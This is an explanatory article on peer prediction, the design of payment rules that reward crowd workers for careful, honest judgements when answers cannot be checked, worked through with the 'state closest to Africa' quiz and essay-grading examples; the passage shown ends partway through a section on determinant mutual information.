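# Eliciting expertise from crowd workers when answers cannot be checked and effort can be withheld

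## What is asked of workers when answers cannot be checked

Crowdsourcing means splitting a large job into small pieces and offering them to an open group of people, usually over the internet. Much of this work involves judgement. People on marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk label images and flag abusive posts, and students in large online courses grade one another's essays. AI companies pay people to say which of two chatbot answers is better and train language models on the replies. The requester sets the tasks, collects the reports and rewards the workers who make them. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) points out that the reward could be points or a share of a course grade instead of money.

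The requester wants careful and candid judgements, but has no correct answers to check them against and cannot see how hard anyone worked. Economists and computer scientists call this problem information elicitation without verification. The requester can influence workers only through the payment rule. The problem is harder when some workers know more than others, because a rule that compares workers with each other can pay less for a better-informed answer.

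### Why there is no answer key

Sometimes no correct answer exists. For example, nobody else can mark a diner's opinion of a restaurant wrong. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, include personal preferences in this category. They also describe cases where a true answer exists but cannot be obtained, such as predictions about the far future.

More often the requester could find the truth, but doing so would take so much work that hiring workers would be pointless. A professor could grade every essay herself, but then she would not need students to grade them. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) observes that monitoring every worker takes as much work as doing all the tasks. The requester may still be able to compare a fraction of the reports with a trusted evaluation. She can check the rest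 only against what other workers reported about the same item. Peer prediction is the general name for schemes that base a worker's pay on how her report compares with other workers' reports.

### The order of events

1. The requester announces a payment rule, which fixes what each worker will receive for every possible set of reports.
2. Each worker decides privately how much effort to spend.
3. The effort gives her a signal, meaning whatever she learns about the task by examining it in that way.
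4. She sends a report, which may or may not match her signal.
5. The requester compares the reports and pays.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes nearly the same sequence for an analyst whom an investor hires to forecast whether a project will succeed. The investor pays after the project succeeds or fails, so she can compare the forecast with the outcome. Someone who hires crowd workers without an answer key has no such outcome to compare their answers with.

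A worker's utility is her payment minus the cost of her effort:

utility = payment − effort cost

Most of the theory assumes that the worker maximises the expected value of this quantity and has no other stake in the result. As an example of what this rules out, Shnayder and colleagues describe a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality because she wants to send it customers.

How much the effort term matters depends on the task. A diner filling in a feedback form already has an opinion of the meal, but a peer reviewer has to read the paper to form one. Dasgupta and Ghosh built their model for tasks like the reviewer's. In their model, a worker who makes no effort is right half the time on a two-answer question, and one who makes full effort is right with some higher probability that varies from person to person.

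### Florida, Maine and a stack of essays

Two examples from *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) recur throughout. The first is the quiz question "Which US state is closest to Africa?" Most people say Florida, but the answer is Maine, whose Quoddy Head peninsula is almost 1,000 miles closer, according to ScienceAlert's *It's a random question, but which US state is closest to Africa?* A worker can pick a state at random, make the plausible guess of Florida, or look it up. An expert knows that the answer is Maine and that nearly everyone else will say Florida.

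In the second example, ten students grade an essay, which may be long or short, well or badly written, and good or bad in substance. Writing and substance usually go together. 40 per cent of essays are good on both counts, 40 per cent are bad on both, and 10 per cent fall into each of the two mixed types. An essay is equally likely to be long or short, whatever its writing or substance. Two of the students can grade with little effort, and eight find it laborious.

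| What the worker examines | Chance of a favourable signal | Effort, low-cost worker | Effort, high-cost worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% if long, 0% if short | 1 | 1 |
| Writing | 90% if well written, 10% if badly written | 2 | 4 |
| Quality | 70% if good, 30% if bad | 5 | 10 |

Each row is a level, a way of examining the task that also yields the signals of the levels below it. The effort figures are totals, so a student who spends enough effort to judge quality has also seen the length and the writing and holds all three signals. Length is the clearest example of a low-effort signal, one that takes little or no effort to obtain and that several workers may share.

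The quality signal is noisy, but it is more useful than the writing signal when a requester combines enough reports. On these figures, a single student's writing signal matches the essay's true quality 74 per cent of the time, and her quality signal only 70 per cent. A requester who bought one report would therefore do better with the writing signal, which takes less effort. But the majority of ten quality signals is right about 90 per cent of the time (tossing a coin for ties), because different students' mistakes tend to cancel. The majority of ten writing signals is right about 80 per cent of the time. Adding students will not improve this, because their reports converge on how well the essay is written, which matches its quality in only eight essays out of ten. Kong and Schoenebeck built their model to capture this kind of systematic bias, whereas earlier models of expertise had treated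 low effort only as a source of extra noise.

### Four ways to arrive at "Florida"

Suppose a worker reports "Florida" for the quiz question. She may have measured badly on a flat map and believed the result. That would be an honest error, which pay cannot remove. Honest error is common among the essay graders. Two students who both judge quality with full care and report exactly what they saw will still disagree 42 per cent of the time. The requester can therefore infer very little about who worked from disagreement alone.

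A worker may also have typed the first state that came to mind. Shirking means not spending the effort needed to obtain the signal the requester wants. Dasgupta and Ghosh's example is a worker who is supposed to screen images for objectionable content but declares them all clean without looking. A student who conscientiously checks the grammar and bases a quality grade on it is also shirking, because she has done some work but not the work the requester is paying for.

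The third possibility is that she knows the answer is Maine but wrote Florida because she expects to be compared with people who will say Florida. This is withholding, which means having the better signal and not reporting it because a more common answer pays more. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, describe the same behaviour in conference reviewing. An evaluator who finds a submission weak, but believes most of her peers will pass nearly everything, reports "acceptable". A worker who withholds has already made the effort and has the knowledge, but the payment rule leads her to keep it from the requester.

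Finally, the workers may have colluded, agreeing beforehand that everyone would write Florida regardless of what they had seen. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out such private deals by assuming that workers never learn whose reports theirs will be compared with. That assumption is reasonable on a large anonymous platform but much less so in a seminar of twelve.

The requester sees the same word in all four cases, but the cases call for different remedies. Adding workers will average out honest error, but it doesn't help if they all withhold the same fact.

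### Best if the others are honest, or best regardless

A payment rule has a truthful equilibrium if effort and honest reporting are each worker's best choice when the others do the same. That condition matters because a worker's best answer can depend on what she expects others to report. Output agreement, the simplest form of peer prediction, pays a worker when her answer matches another worker's. The Maine expert's best answer is Maine if she expects to be matched with another expert who will answer honestly, but Florida if she expects a typical member of the public, even though her knowledge is the same in both cases.

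The same rule can also have uninformative equilibria, in which the reports contain no information about what the requester wants to know, yet no worker gains by changing her behavior alone. If everyone else marks every essay "good", a student who reads carefully and marks one "bad" will match no one. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, note that peer prediction always has such equilibria, and that they typically require less effort from workers than the truthful one. So proving that a truthful equilibrium exists does not show which equilibrium real workers will reach.

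A rule offers a stronger guarantee, called dominant truthfulness, if a worker maximises her expected payment by honestly reporting what she has learned, whatever the others do. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) sets this as one of its design goals. Under such a rule, the Maine expert has reason to report honestly even if she expects her peers not to.

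Dominant truthfulness, however, concerns only what workers report, not whether they put in effort. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) point out that a flat fee is dominantly truthful, because nobody gains by lying when every report earns the same, but nobody gains by working either. If a high-cost student receives 12 for an essay whatever she reports, she ends up with 2 if she judges its quality and 12 if she never opens it. The definition still counts her as truthful if she learns nothing and reports nothing.

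### One question or many

In the single-task setting, payment depends on answers to one question, such as the Africa question. When two workers agree, the requester cannot tell from one answer each whether both examined the task or both gave the answer they always give. Designs for this setting usually ask workers for additional information, commonly a prediction of what others will say.

In the multi-task setting, each worker answers several questions, and payment can depend on the whole set. If a student grades twenty essays and calls them all "good", the requester can see that her agreement with a classmate on the twentieth means little. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that designs of this type need only the workers' answers, not predictions. However, these designs assume that a worker has the same expectations about each question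 before looking at it. Twenty essays on one assignment nearly satisfy this assumption, but a quiz with one question about Africa and another about tax law does not.

### Paying for a forecast

Several of the payment schemes for this problem rest on an older tool. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability she announced and the event that then occurred. The rule is proper if announcing her real belief gives her the highest expected payment, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives her less. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. If she announces a distribution q and the event x occurs, her score is

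L(x, q) = ln q(x),

the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

Suppose a student judges an essay's writing and receives a favourable signal. The requester asks her how likely another student judging the same essay's writing is to have received a favourable signal too. On the figures above, the two signals agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so her honest forecast is 0.82. Her scores for four possible announcements are as follows.

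| Announced probability | Score if the other signal is favourable | Score if it is unfavourable | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.82 | −0.198 | −1.715 | −0.471 |
| 0.95 | −0.051 | −2.996 | −0.581 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | −4.605 | −0.837 |

Reporting one's true belief gives the highest average score. Exaggerating to 0.99 does worse than claiming ignorance at 0.50, because the penalty for confident mistakes is so heavy. In general, a forecaster who believes p but reports q scores lower on average than if they had reported p, by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The scores are negative, but the requester can add a constant to all of them, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing how the reports rank.

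The multiplier matters because a proper rule may still not pay enough to make the research worthwhile, as Liu and Saona stress. A student who skips the essay can do no better than report 0.50, for an expected score of −0.693. Judging the writing raises that to −0.471, a gain of about 0.22. Since this takes a low-cost student 2 units of effort and a high-cost student 4, the requester must multiply the scores by just over 9 to motivate the low-cost student and just over 18 to motivate the high-cost one. If the multiplier is too low for a student, that student will skip the essay and honestly report 0.50.

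Properness also assumes that workers care only about the average payment. Liu and Saona show what can happen when they also care about risk, using a quadratic rule that pays 100[1 − (r − x)²] for an announced probability r, where x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An analyst who believes the probability of success is 0.75 and announces it receives 93.75 if the outcome is success and 43.75 if it is failure, an average of 81.25. Announcing 0.50 pays 75 in either case. If she dislikes risk enough, she will announce 0.50, and the investor will record a belief she does not hold.

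In ordinary forecasting, an investor eventually sees the project succeed or fail, but in the essay example the requester sees only the second student's report, never the signal behind it. The first student's best policy is still to state her real belief about what that report will be. But if she thinks her classmate is tossing a coin, that belief is 0.50 whether or not she has read the essay, and she loses the gain of 0.22 that was supposed to reward her for reading it.

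## Paying workers for agreement, and why experts hide what they know

Output agreement, which pays workers when their answers match, needs no forecasts. The best-known example is the ESP Game of Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, who also coined the term. Two players see the same image, type words that describe it, and score points when they both type the same word. The game had collected labels for more than a hundred million images by the time Waggoner and Chen (2014) analysed such schemes in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*. They use "output agreement" for any rule that pays less the further apart two answers are. Someone buying transcriptions, for instance, could pay a fixed sum minus the number of edits needed to turn one transcript into the other.

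Waggoner and Chen also point out that the game is likely to miss specialist knowledge. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because her partner may not know the species.

### The price of saying Maine

Suppose a match on the Africa question pays one dollar, and that 70 per cent of the other workers will answer Florida, 10 per cent Maine and 20 per cent some other state. A report's expected payment is one dollar times the share of other workers who give the same answer. If looking up the answer takes effort worth five cents, a worker has these options:

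| What the worker does | Expected payment | Effort cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses Florida without checking | $0.70 | $0 | $0.70 |
| Looks it up and reports Maine | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Looks it up and reports Florida | $0.70 | $0.05 | $0.65 |

A worker who does not know the answer earns nothing by looking it up, so she has no reason to check. An expert who already knows the answer does not need to look it up, but she gives up 60 cents by reporting it. Raising the prize to ten dollars would only raise that loss to six dollars.

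Maine would pay more than Florida if enough experts reported it. Suppose the 10 per cent are the experts, and everyone else keeps splitting seven to two between Florida and the other states. Honest experts would then have to make up about 44 per cent of the crowd before Maine paid more. They would also have to expect each other to be honest. If an expert expects half of her fellow experts to answer Florida instead, Maine never pays more, however many experts there are.

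### When the honest answer is the likeliest match

Write Pr[y | x] for the probability that another worker's signal is y, given that one's own signal is x. If the other worker is honest, reporting r earns a match with probability Pr[r | x]. Honesty therefore pays best when

Pr[x | x] > Pr[y | x] for every other signal y.

In other words, a worker must believe that a peer is more likely to have the same signal as her than any other. In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) call such beliefs self-dominating. Workers can start from different beliefs, as long as each one's beliefs meet this condition. People counting the customers in a restaurant at the same moment will normally meet it, since each expects the others to see what she sees.

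Honest opinions are harder to elicit by paying for agreement. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or mediocre, and that 90 per cent of buyers like a good product and 60 per cent like a mediocre one. A buyer who likes it thinks another buyer is 78 per cent likely to like it too, so she reports honestly. A buyer who dislikes it still thinks another buyer is 66 per cent likely to like it, so she does better by saying she liked it. Her bad experience has, however, raised her estimate of the share of unhappy buyers from 25 to 34 per cent. Output agreement does not use that increase, while schemes that correct for chance agreement do.

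When a mistake is common, the condition holds for workers who make it but not for those who know the right answer. Someone who sincerely believes the answer is Florida expects most others to believe it too, so she reports what she thinks. An expert expects to be outnumbered, so she gives the requester a dishonest answer.

The condition is much easier to meet when neither answer is more common beforehand. In the running example, half of the essays are good. A student who has judged an essay's quality thinks a classmate who has done the same is 58 per cent likely to share her verdict, whether it is favourable or unfavourable, so she expects to do better by reporting it honestly. With two equally common answers, any positive correlation between workers' signals satisfies the condition.

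This calculation assumes that the student sees only "favourable" or "unfavourable". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, let her form a finer impression. In their example, each impression is a number, the sum of the essay's quality and a personal error, both drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The teacher asks students to report "high" if their impression exceeds 0.1, just above average, and "low" otherwise. Taken as two groups, the students pass the test. On average, those above 0.1 think a classmate is 64 per cent likely to be above it too, and those below it think a classmate is 69 per cent likely to be below.

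A student whose impression is 0.11 knows that her own error probably pushed the number up, so she expects a classmate's impression to be nearer the average. She puts the chance that it exceeds 0.1 at about 48 per cent, so she reports "low". In this model, a student's best reply to any bar her classmates use is to apply one twice as far from the average. As students adjust over many essays, a bar that starts above average drifts upwards until everyone reports "low" about everything, and a bar that starts below average drifts the other way. A bar set exactly at the average would stay there, but the slightest disturbance would start it moving. The teacher would therefore have to know the average precisely, and could not ask for any other standard.

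### What agreement brings out

Output agreement brings out some of what workers know. Waggoner and Chen identify that part as common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If two players can both tell dogs from other animals, and both are aware of this, then "dog" is common knowledge when they see a dachshund. If one of them cannot tell dachshunds from other dogs, "dachshund" is not common knowledge, even if the other player is sure of it.

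They prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which both workers give the best answer that their common knowledge supports. Both workers can work out that answer, so their reports match exactly, and a worker who changed hers would move away from the other's and be paid less. The result holds for any question with a single best answer for each state of belief, and the requester needs to know nothing about the workers. But it assumes that the workers share the same beliefs before they look, and that each knows what kinds of things the other can observe. It also takes their knowledge as given, so it does not show that anyone would make an effort to acquire it.

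If the public's shared starting belief favours Florida and only a few people know better, the common-knowledge answer is Florida. Among geographers who all know the answer, and know this about each other, it is Maine. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, therefore suggest choosing a group of experts to play against each other, but the requester often does not know who the experts are. Kong and Schoenebeck think the restriction to common knowledge rules out crowdsourcing anything beyond simple labelling. Waggoner and Chen are less concerned, because in many crowdsourcing markets the requester wants a consensus and can hardly tell private knowledge from noise.

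Workers may not even reach the common-knowledge answer. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, two players, here called Amanda and Ben, must say whether a hidden symbol is a star or a triangle, and earn 1 if their answers match. There are three possible situations.

| Situation | Probability | Symbol | What Amanda knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Star | It is 1 | It is 1 or 2 |
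| 2 | 0.35 | Triangle | It is 2 or 3 | It is 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | Triangle | It is 2 or 3 | It is 3 |

Amanda always knows the symbol. Suppose she starts out by planning to report it.

1. When Ben knows only that the situation is 1 or 2, he thinks 1 slightly more likely (53 per cent), so he says "star". In situation 3 he says "triangle".
2. Amanda anticipates this. When she sees a triangle, she thinks the situation is 2 with probability 58 per cent, in which case Ben will say "star". She therefore says "star" too.
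3. Amanda now says "star" whatever she sees, so Ben does the same.

The symbol is a triangle 60 per cent of the time, and "triangle" is the answer their common knowledge supports. In situation 3 both players are certain that it is a triangle, yet both say "star". Waggoner and Chen show that similar reasoning can lead players to the wrong answer even when the right one is almost certain. This can happen when the question asks for the most likely value, as multiple-choice questions usually do, or for a median. When it asks for an average, such as the expected number of cells in a microscope image, and pay falls with the square of the distance between the two estimates, the same back-and-forth reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer.

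### Why no payment rule can promise more

Waggoner and Chen prove that no payment rule can guarantee workers a strict incentive to give answers more specific than common knowledge, unless the requester restricts the kinds of information the workers may have.

To see why, imagine one geographer among workers who have learned nothing about the question, so their reports follow the same pattern whether the nearest state is Maine or Florida. The geographer's pay depends only on her report and theirs, so whichever report earns her the most if the answer is Maine also earns her the most if it is Florida. No payment formula can make the true answer strictly her best report in both cases.

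A flat fee is an exception to the result only because it gives her no reason to prefer either answer. The proof also needs only one difficult crowd, and many real crowds are easier. In the Florida example, a tenth of the other workers answer Maine, presumably because it is true, so their reports contain some trace of the truth. A requester willing to assume something about who knows what can try to use that trace. Every scheme in Waggoner and Chen's survey that is claimed to elicit more than common knowledge relies on such an assumption.

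They also show why uninformative equilibria are so hard to eliminate. Suppose all the workers ignore the task. They are then playing an ordinary game in which each picks an answer and the payment rule determines what they earn. The mathematician John Nash proved that any game with a finite number of players and choices has an equilibrium, though the players may have to choose at random. This remains an equilibrium when the workers can see the task, because nobody else's report depends on it. A worker cannot use what she sees to predict the other reports, so she still gains nothing by changing her own. Whenever there is a finite list of possible answers, then, every payment rule has at least one equilibrium in which the reports contain no information.

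Under output agreement these equilibria also pay well. Students who all mark every essay "good" earn the full payment every time, whereas careful and honest graders match only 58 per cent of the time. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that, for a large class of payment rules, honesty can never pay strictly more than every arrangement in which the workers swap labels, for example by all writing "good" for bad essays and "bad" for good ones. This limit applies when the requester does not know the workers' prior beliefs. The ESP Game pairs players at random, so they have little besides the image to coordinate on.

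### Paying for agreement on rankings

In one common type of task, simple agreement works well. For the conference reviewer who is tempted to pass weak papers along with everyone else, Chen and colleagues propose replacing the verdicts with a ranking of the papers. The payment rule goes through every pair of papers and compares two reviewers' rankings:

score = pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order

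The Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. If one reviewer ranks three papers A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 2 − 1 = 1. A reviewer's total is the sum of her scores against all the other reviewers, and a random ranking scores zero on average.

Ranking helps because it removes the popular answer. The reviewer may be sure that her peers will call a paper acceptable, but before reading she has no reason to think they will prefer it to the one next to it. Each comparison begins at even odds, as the essay grades did, and what she reads tips it one way. Chen and colleagues' condition for this has three parts:

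- Before anyone looks, the items are interchangeable.
- A worker's errors do not depend on which item is which.
- If A is truly better than B, any set of impressions that puts A ahead is more likely than the same set with the impressions of A and B exchanged.

Given these assumptions, a worker who considers everything she has noticed will still think a peer is more likely to order any pair as she does than to reverse it. The rule therefore avoids the difficulty that Frongillo and colleagues found with a fixed bar. Some workers may be more accurate than others. Several standard models of ranking satisfy the condition, including the Thurstone model, in which each worker sees an item's true value plus a bell-curve error.

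The third part can fail when errors have a much higher chance of extreme values. Chen and colleagues give an example with such errors in which two impressions are more likely to arise in the wrong order than in the right one. They also prove that wherever the third part fails, there is a situation in which no fixed rule that rewards agreement of this kind makes honesty an equilibrium.

The Africa question fails the first part. People believe, before they look at a map, that Florida is closer to Africa than Maine is, so an expert asked to rank the states would expect most of her peers to put these two in the wrong order. Ranking helps with unfamiliar papers because workers start with no shared misconception about them.

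When the condition holds and the other workers are honest, an honest ranking earns the highest average payment. It also gives at least as good a chance as any other ranking of earning any given amount or more, which economists call stochastic dominance. A worker who dislikes risk, or who receives a bonus only above some cutoff, therefore still has no reason to misreport. Chen and colleagues prove this by starting from a dishonest ranking and repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order until the ranking is honest. Each swap changes a single comparison with each peer and either improves the distribution of possible payments or leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues showed that plain output agreement has the same property when workers' beliefs are self-dominating, because each question pays either the full amount or nothing.

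Chen and colleagues checked the result on simulated rankings that satisfied their condition, and honest reports did better at every payment level. They also tested the rule on SUSHI, a dataset of people's preferences among kinds of sushi, which need not satisfy the condition. In each of 600 trials, they drew 25 people's rankings of ten items, treated these as honest, and compared what each person would have earned with what the same person would have earned by submitting a random ranking. The real rankings earned high payments considerably more often, but they did not do better at every level, so strict dominance failed. When the researchers scrambled one person's ranking step by step, that person's average payment fell. The test shows that the rule would reward genuine rankings over careless ones, but not how people would behave if they were paid by it, since nobody in the dataset was.

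The dominance result compares one dishonest worker with honest peers, so it does not rule out collusion. If all the reviewers rank papers by submission number, they agree on every pair and earn the maximum. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues shuffle and relabel the items separately for each worker, so that workers share no numbering. They prove that when workers cannot coordinate on such an outside index, no joint strategy pays more than honesty, and the only one that pays as much is for everyone to reverse her honest ranking. Shuffling does not hide features of the items themselves, so reviewers who can see the authors' institutions could still rank the papers by prestige. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would work less well in that case.

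## Paying only for agreement beyond chance

Under output agreement, the buyer who disliked a popular product earned more by saying "liked", even though her experience had raised her estimate of the share of unhappy buyers from 25 to 34 per cent. Suppose the requester instead pays 1 for a match and always subtracts the original estimate of the reported answer's share. The buyer then earns 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 on average for "disliked" and 0.66 − 0.75 = −0.09 for "liked", so the honest answer pays better.

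A requester rarely knows in advance how often workers will agree by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed how to estimate this rate and subtract it when each worker does several similar tasks. If one worker's answer about one item matches another worker's answer about a different item, the items cannot be the reason, so the rate of such matches measures how often the workers agree by chance.

### A bonus and a penalty

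Suppose Nora and Paul are grading essays as "good" or "bad". In the simplest version of the mechanism:

1. The requester gives them one essay in common and at least one other each, without telling them which essay they share.
2. Each earns 1 if their grades for the shared essay match.
3. The requester picks one of Nora's other essays and a different one of Paul's, and subtracts 1 if those two grades match.
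4. She multiplies the result by a fixed payment scale.

The score before scaling is 1, 0 or −1, and the requester can add 1 to avoid negative payments. A fuller version replaces the single comparison in step 3 with how often each worker gives each answer on other essays. If Nora called 75 per cent of her other essays good and Paul called 60 per cent of his good, they would match by chance with probability 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55. A match on the shared essay then scores 0.45, and a mismatch scores −0.55.

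Suppose half of all essays are good, and a grader who makes an effort is right 80 per cent of the time. Two careful graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Their grades for two different essays match half the time. If Paul is careful and honest, Nora can expect the following.

| What Nora does | Match on the shared essay | Match on different essays | Average score |
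|---|---|---|---|
| Grades carefully and honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always writes "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Grades carefully and reports the opposite | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

If Nora and Paul both write "good" on everything, they collect every bonus and pay every penalty, so they also score zero. Under output agreement, the same behaviour earned the full payment every time.

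With accuracies p for Nora and q for Paul, the average score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − ½ = 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

Nora's score rises with her own accuracy as long as Paul does better than guessing. If she were right 90 per cent of the time, she would earn 0.24. If Paul guesses, she earns nothing however well she works.

Honest work also earns less when one answer is much more common than the other. If a share h of the items is good, the score above is multiplied by 4h(1 − h). In Dasgupta and Ghosh's example of screening images, suppose 99 per cent are clean. Two screeners who are right 80 per cent of the time then score only 0.007 per image, because careful and lazy workers alike will usually agree.

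To make effort worthwhile, the scaled score must exceed the effort cost c:

payment scale > c / [2(p − ½)(q − ½)].

The scale must be about 5.6 times the effort cost for the 80 per cent graders and about 140 times for the image screeners. The students in the running example judge quality correctly 70 per cent of the time, so they score 0.08. If their only alternative were to do nothing, the requester would need a scale of 62.5 to motivate a low-cost student and 125 to motivate a high-cost one.

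Because workers can differ in accuracy and put effort into only some tasks, Dasgupta and Ghosh need two conditions on how the requester assigns comparisons. Each report must count as much towards penalties as towards bonuses. Otherwise, a student could safely give the more common grade to an essay that counted only towards a bonus. A worker must also expect equally accurate partners on all her tasks, or she would shirk on those where she expected the least accurate partners. Under these conditions, full effort and honesty form an equilibrium. When workers cannot tell the tasks apart beforehand, no other equilibrium pays more, though workers would earn the same if they all reversed every grade.

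It is still an equilibrium for everyone to shirk and earn zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that this equilibrium disappears if there is any chance, however small, that a worker's partner is a trusted grader who always reports honestly. The requester doesn't need to know which graders are trusted, but the payment scale has to grow as that chance shrinks. If 5 per cent of comparisons are with a trusted grader who is right 80 per cent of the time, and everyone else guesses, a careful report earns 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009 before scaling, so the scale must exceed 111 times the effort cost.

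### When "fair" is nearly "poor"

With more than two possible answers, counting only exact matches can reward workers for being vague. Suppose the grades are now "poor", "fair" and "good", and that honest graders use them for 30, 30 and 40 per cent of essays. The table shows how much more often each pair of grades occurs on a shared essay than on two different essays. For example, both graders say "poor" on 15 per cent of shared essays and would do so on 9 per cent by chance. The difference is 0.06.

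| Nora's grade | Paul: poor | Paul: fair | Paul: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Fair | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Good | −0.08 | −0.06 | +0.14 |

Honest graders earn 0.24, the sum of the diagonal, when they are paid for exact matches beyond chance. If both write "poor" whenever they think "poor" or "fair", they also collect the two entries of 0.02 and earn 0.28. Shnayder and colleagues prove that exact matching is safe from such arrangements when answers are categorical, meaning that one grader's answer makes every different answer from the other grader less likely than before. Answers about whether an animal swims, flies or walks are probably categorical, but grades on a scale usually aren't.

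They checked this against 325,523 peer assessments of 104 assignment questions in 17 online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Nobody had paid the students under such a scheme, so the researchers had to assume that the recorded grades were close to what the students thought.

Their remedy, the correlated agreement mechanism, keeps the bonus and the penalty but counts two answers as matching whenever their entry in the table is positive, so "poor" now matches "fair". Honest graders earn the sum of all the positive entries, 0.28. No other reporting strategy can earn more, because a strategy only determines which entries are counted, and the sum is largest when it includes every positive entry and no negative ones. A grader who always gives the same answer earns zero, because this selects whole rows or columns,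 each of which adds up to zero.

Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness. It means that no combination of strategies earns more on average than honesty by both workers, and that a combination earns strictly less if either worker's answers don't depend on what she saw. Other strategies can still earn as much as honesty if both workers' answers do depend on what they saw. In the example, a grader who thinks "fair" and writes "poor" loses nothing, because both grades match the same answers. The payment therefore rewards careful reading but gives graders no incentive to report accurately which of those two grades they chose.

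Strong truthfulness allows ties only when both workers relabel their answers in the same way. Correlated agreement comes closer to this standard when no two grades have the same pattern of positive and negative entries, which was true of roughly half of the course questions. The patterns all differ, for example, on a five-point scale where each grade is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbours. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no mechanism of this kind that uses only the signs can be strongly truthful in more situations than correlated agreement. They also give examples where even a designer who knew the exact figures could not achieve strong truthfulness.

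The requester needs to know only the signs of the entries in the table, not their sizes. If she knows the signs, two workers and three tasks are enough. If not, she can split the tasks into two halves and use the reports from each half to estimate the signs for scoring the other. Workers might try to distort the estimate, but even if they could choose the signs themselves, they could not earn more than honest workers earn with the correct ones. With estimated signs, the guarantee is approximate, and the bound on the number of tasks it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so moving from two grades to five multiplies the bound by about 16.

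### Agreement as shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck showed in their 2016 framework that these scores measure something more general. Mutual information is the amount that one variable reveals about another. There are several ways to measure it, and the total-variation version adds up how far each pair of answers departs from chance:

MI(X; Y) = Σ |Pr[x, y] − Pr[x] Pr[y]|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers x and y. Two graders who are each right 80 per cent of the time give each matching pair of grades with probability 0.34 and each mismatched pair with probability 0.16. Chance alone would give 0.25 for all four. The four differences of 0.09 add up to 0.36, which is twice the score of 0.18. For the three-grade table the sum is 0.56, twice the correlated agreement score of 0.28. The factor is always two, because the positive and negative entries of such a table cancel out.

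The best-known version, due to the mathematician Claude Shannon, is

I(X; Y) = Σ Pr[x, y] ln(Pr[x, y] / (Pr[x] Pr[y])).

For the 80 per cent graders it equals 0.066. Both versions are zero when the reports are independent, and both satisfy information monotonicity, which Kong and Schoenebeck's argument relies on. This means that if a worker distorts or discards part of her signal without learning anything more about her peer's report, the mutual information between their reports cannot rise.

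For the total-variation version, this is because a distorted report mixes rows of the table of differences, so each new entry is a weighted sum of old ones. Entries with opposite signs partly cancel when mixed, which lowers the total, while mixing entries with the same sign leaves it unchanged. If Nora reverses one grade in four at random, her accuracy falls from 80 to 65 per cent and the mutual information from 0.36 to 0.18.

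If the requester pays Nora the mutual information between her report and Paul's, lying cannot help her. Any rule she uses to turn what she saw into what she writes can lose information about Paul's report but cannot add any. This holds however Paul reports, so the payment is dominantly truthful. Dasgupta and Ghosh's score is not dominantly truthful, because if Paul reverses all his grades, honest work earns Nora −0.18 and she would do better to reverse hers too. The mutual information is 0.36 whether or not either of them reverses the grades, because a reliably reversed report is just as informative.

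Kong and Schoenebeck also add effort to the model. A worker either makes the full effort and receives her signal, or makes none and learns nothing. With a suitable measure, her best choice is either to do no work or to work on everything and report honestly (or relabel her answers consistently). Her choice depends on how many others are working. Suppose the requester pays the 80 per cent graders ten times Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. A worker whose effort costs 1 will work if at least 56 per cent of her possible partners are careful and honest, while one whose effort costs 1.5 needs at least 83 per cent.

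The main obstacle to using this payment is that the requester sees only a limited set of reports, not the probabilities behind them. With Shannon's measure, for example, no formula gives the right average payment from any fixed number of tasks. Kong and Schoenebeck assumed an unlimited number of tasks.

### Why three tasks are too few

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), by Yuqing Kong, found a measure that a requester can estimate from a few tasks. Determinant mutual information, or DMI, starts from the table of probabilities for each pair of reports. It takes the determinant of that table and squares it. For two possible answers, with a and d the probabilities of the two matching pairs and b and c those of the mismatched pairs, this is

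DMI = (ad − bc)².

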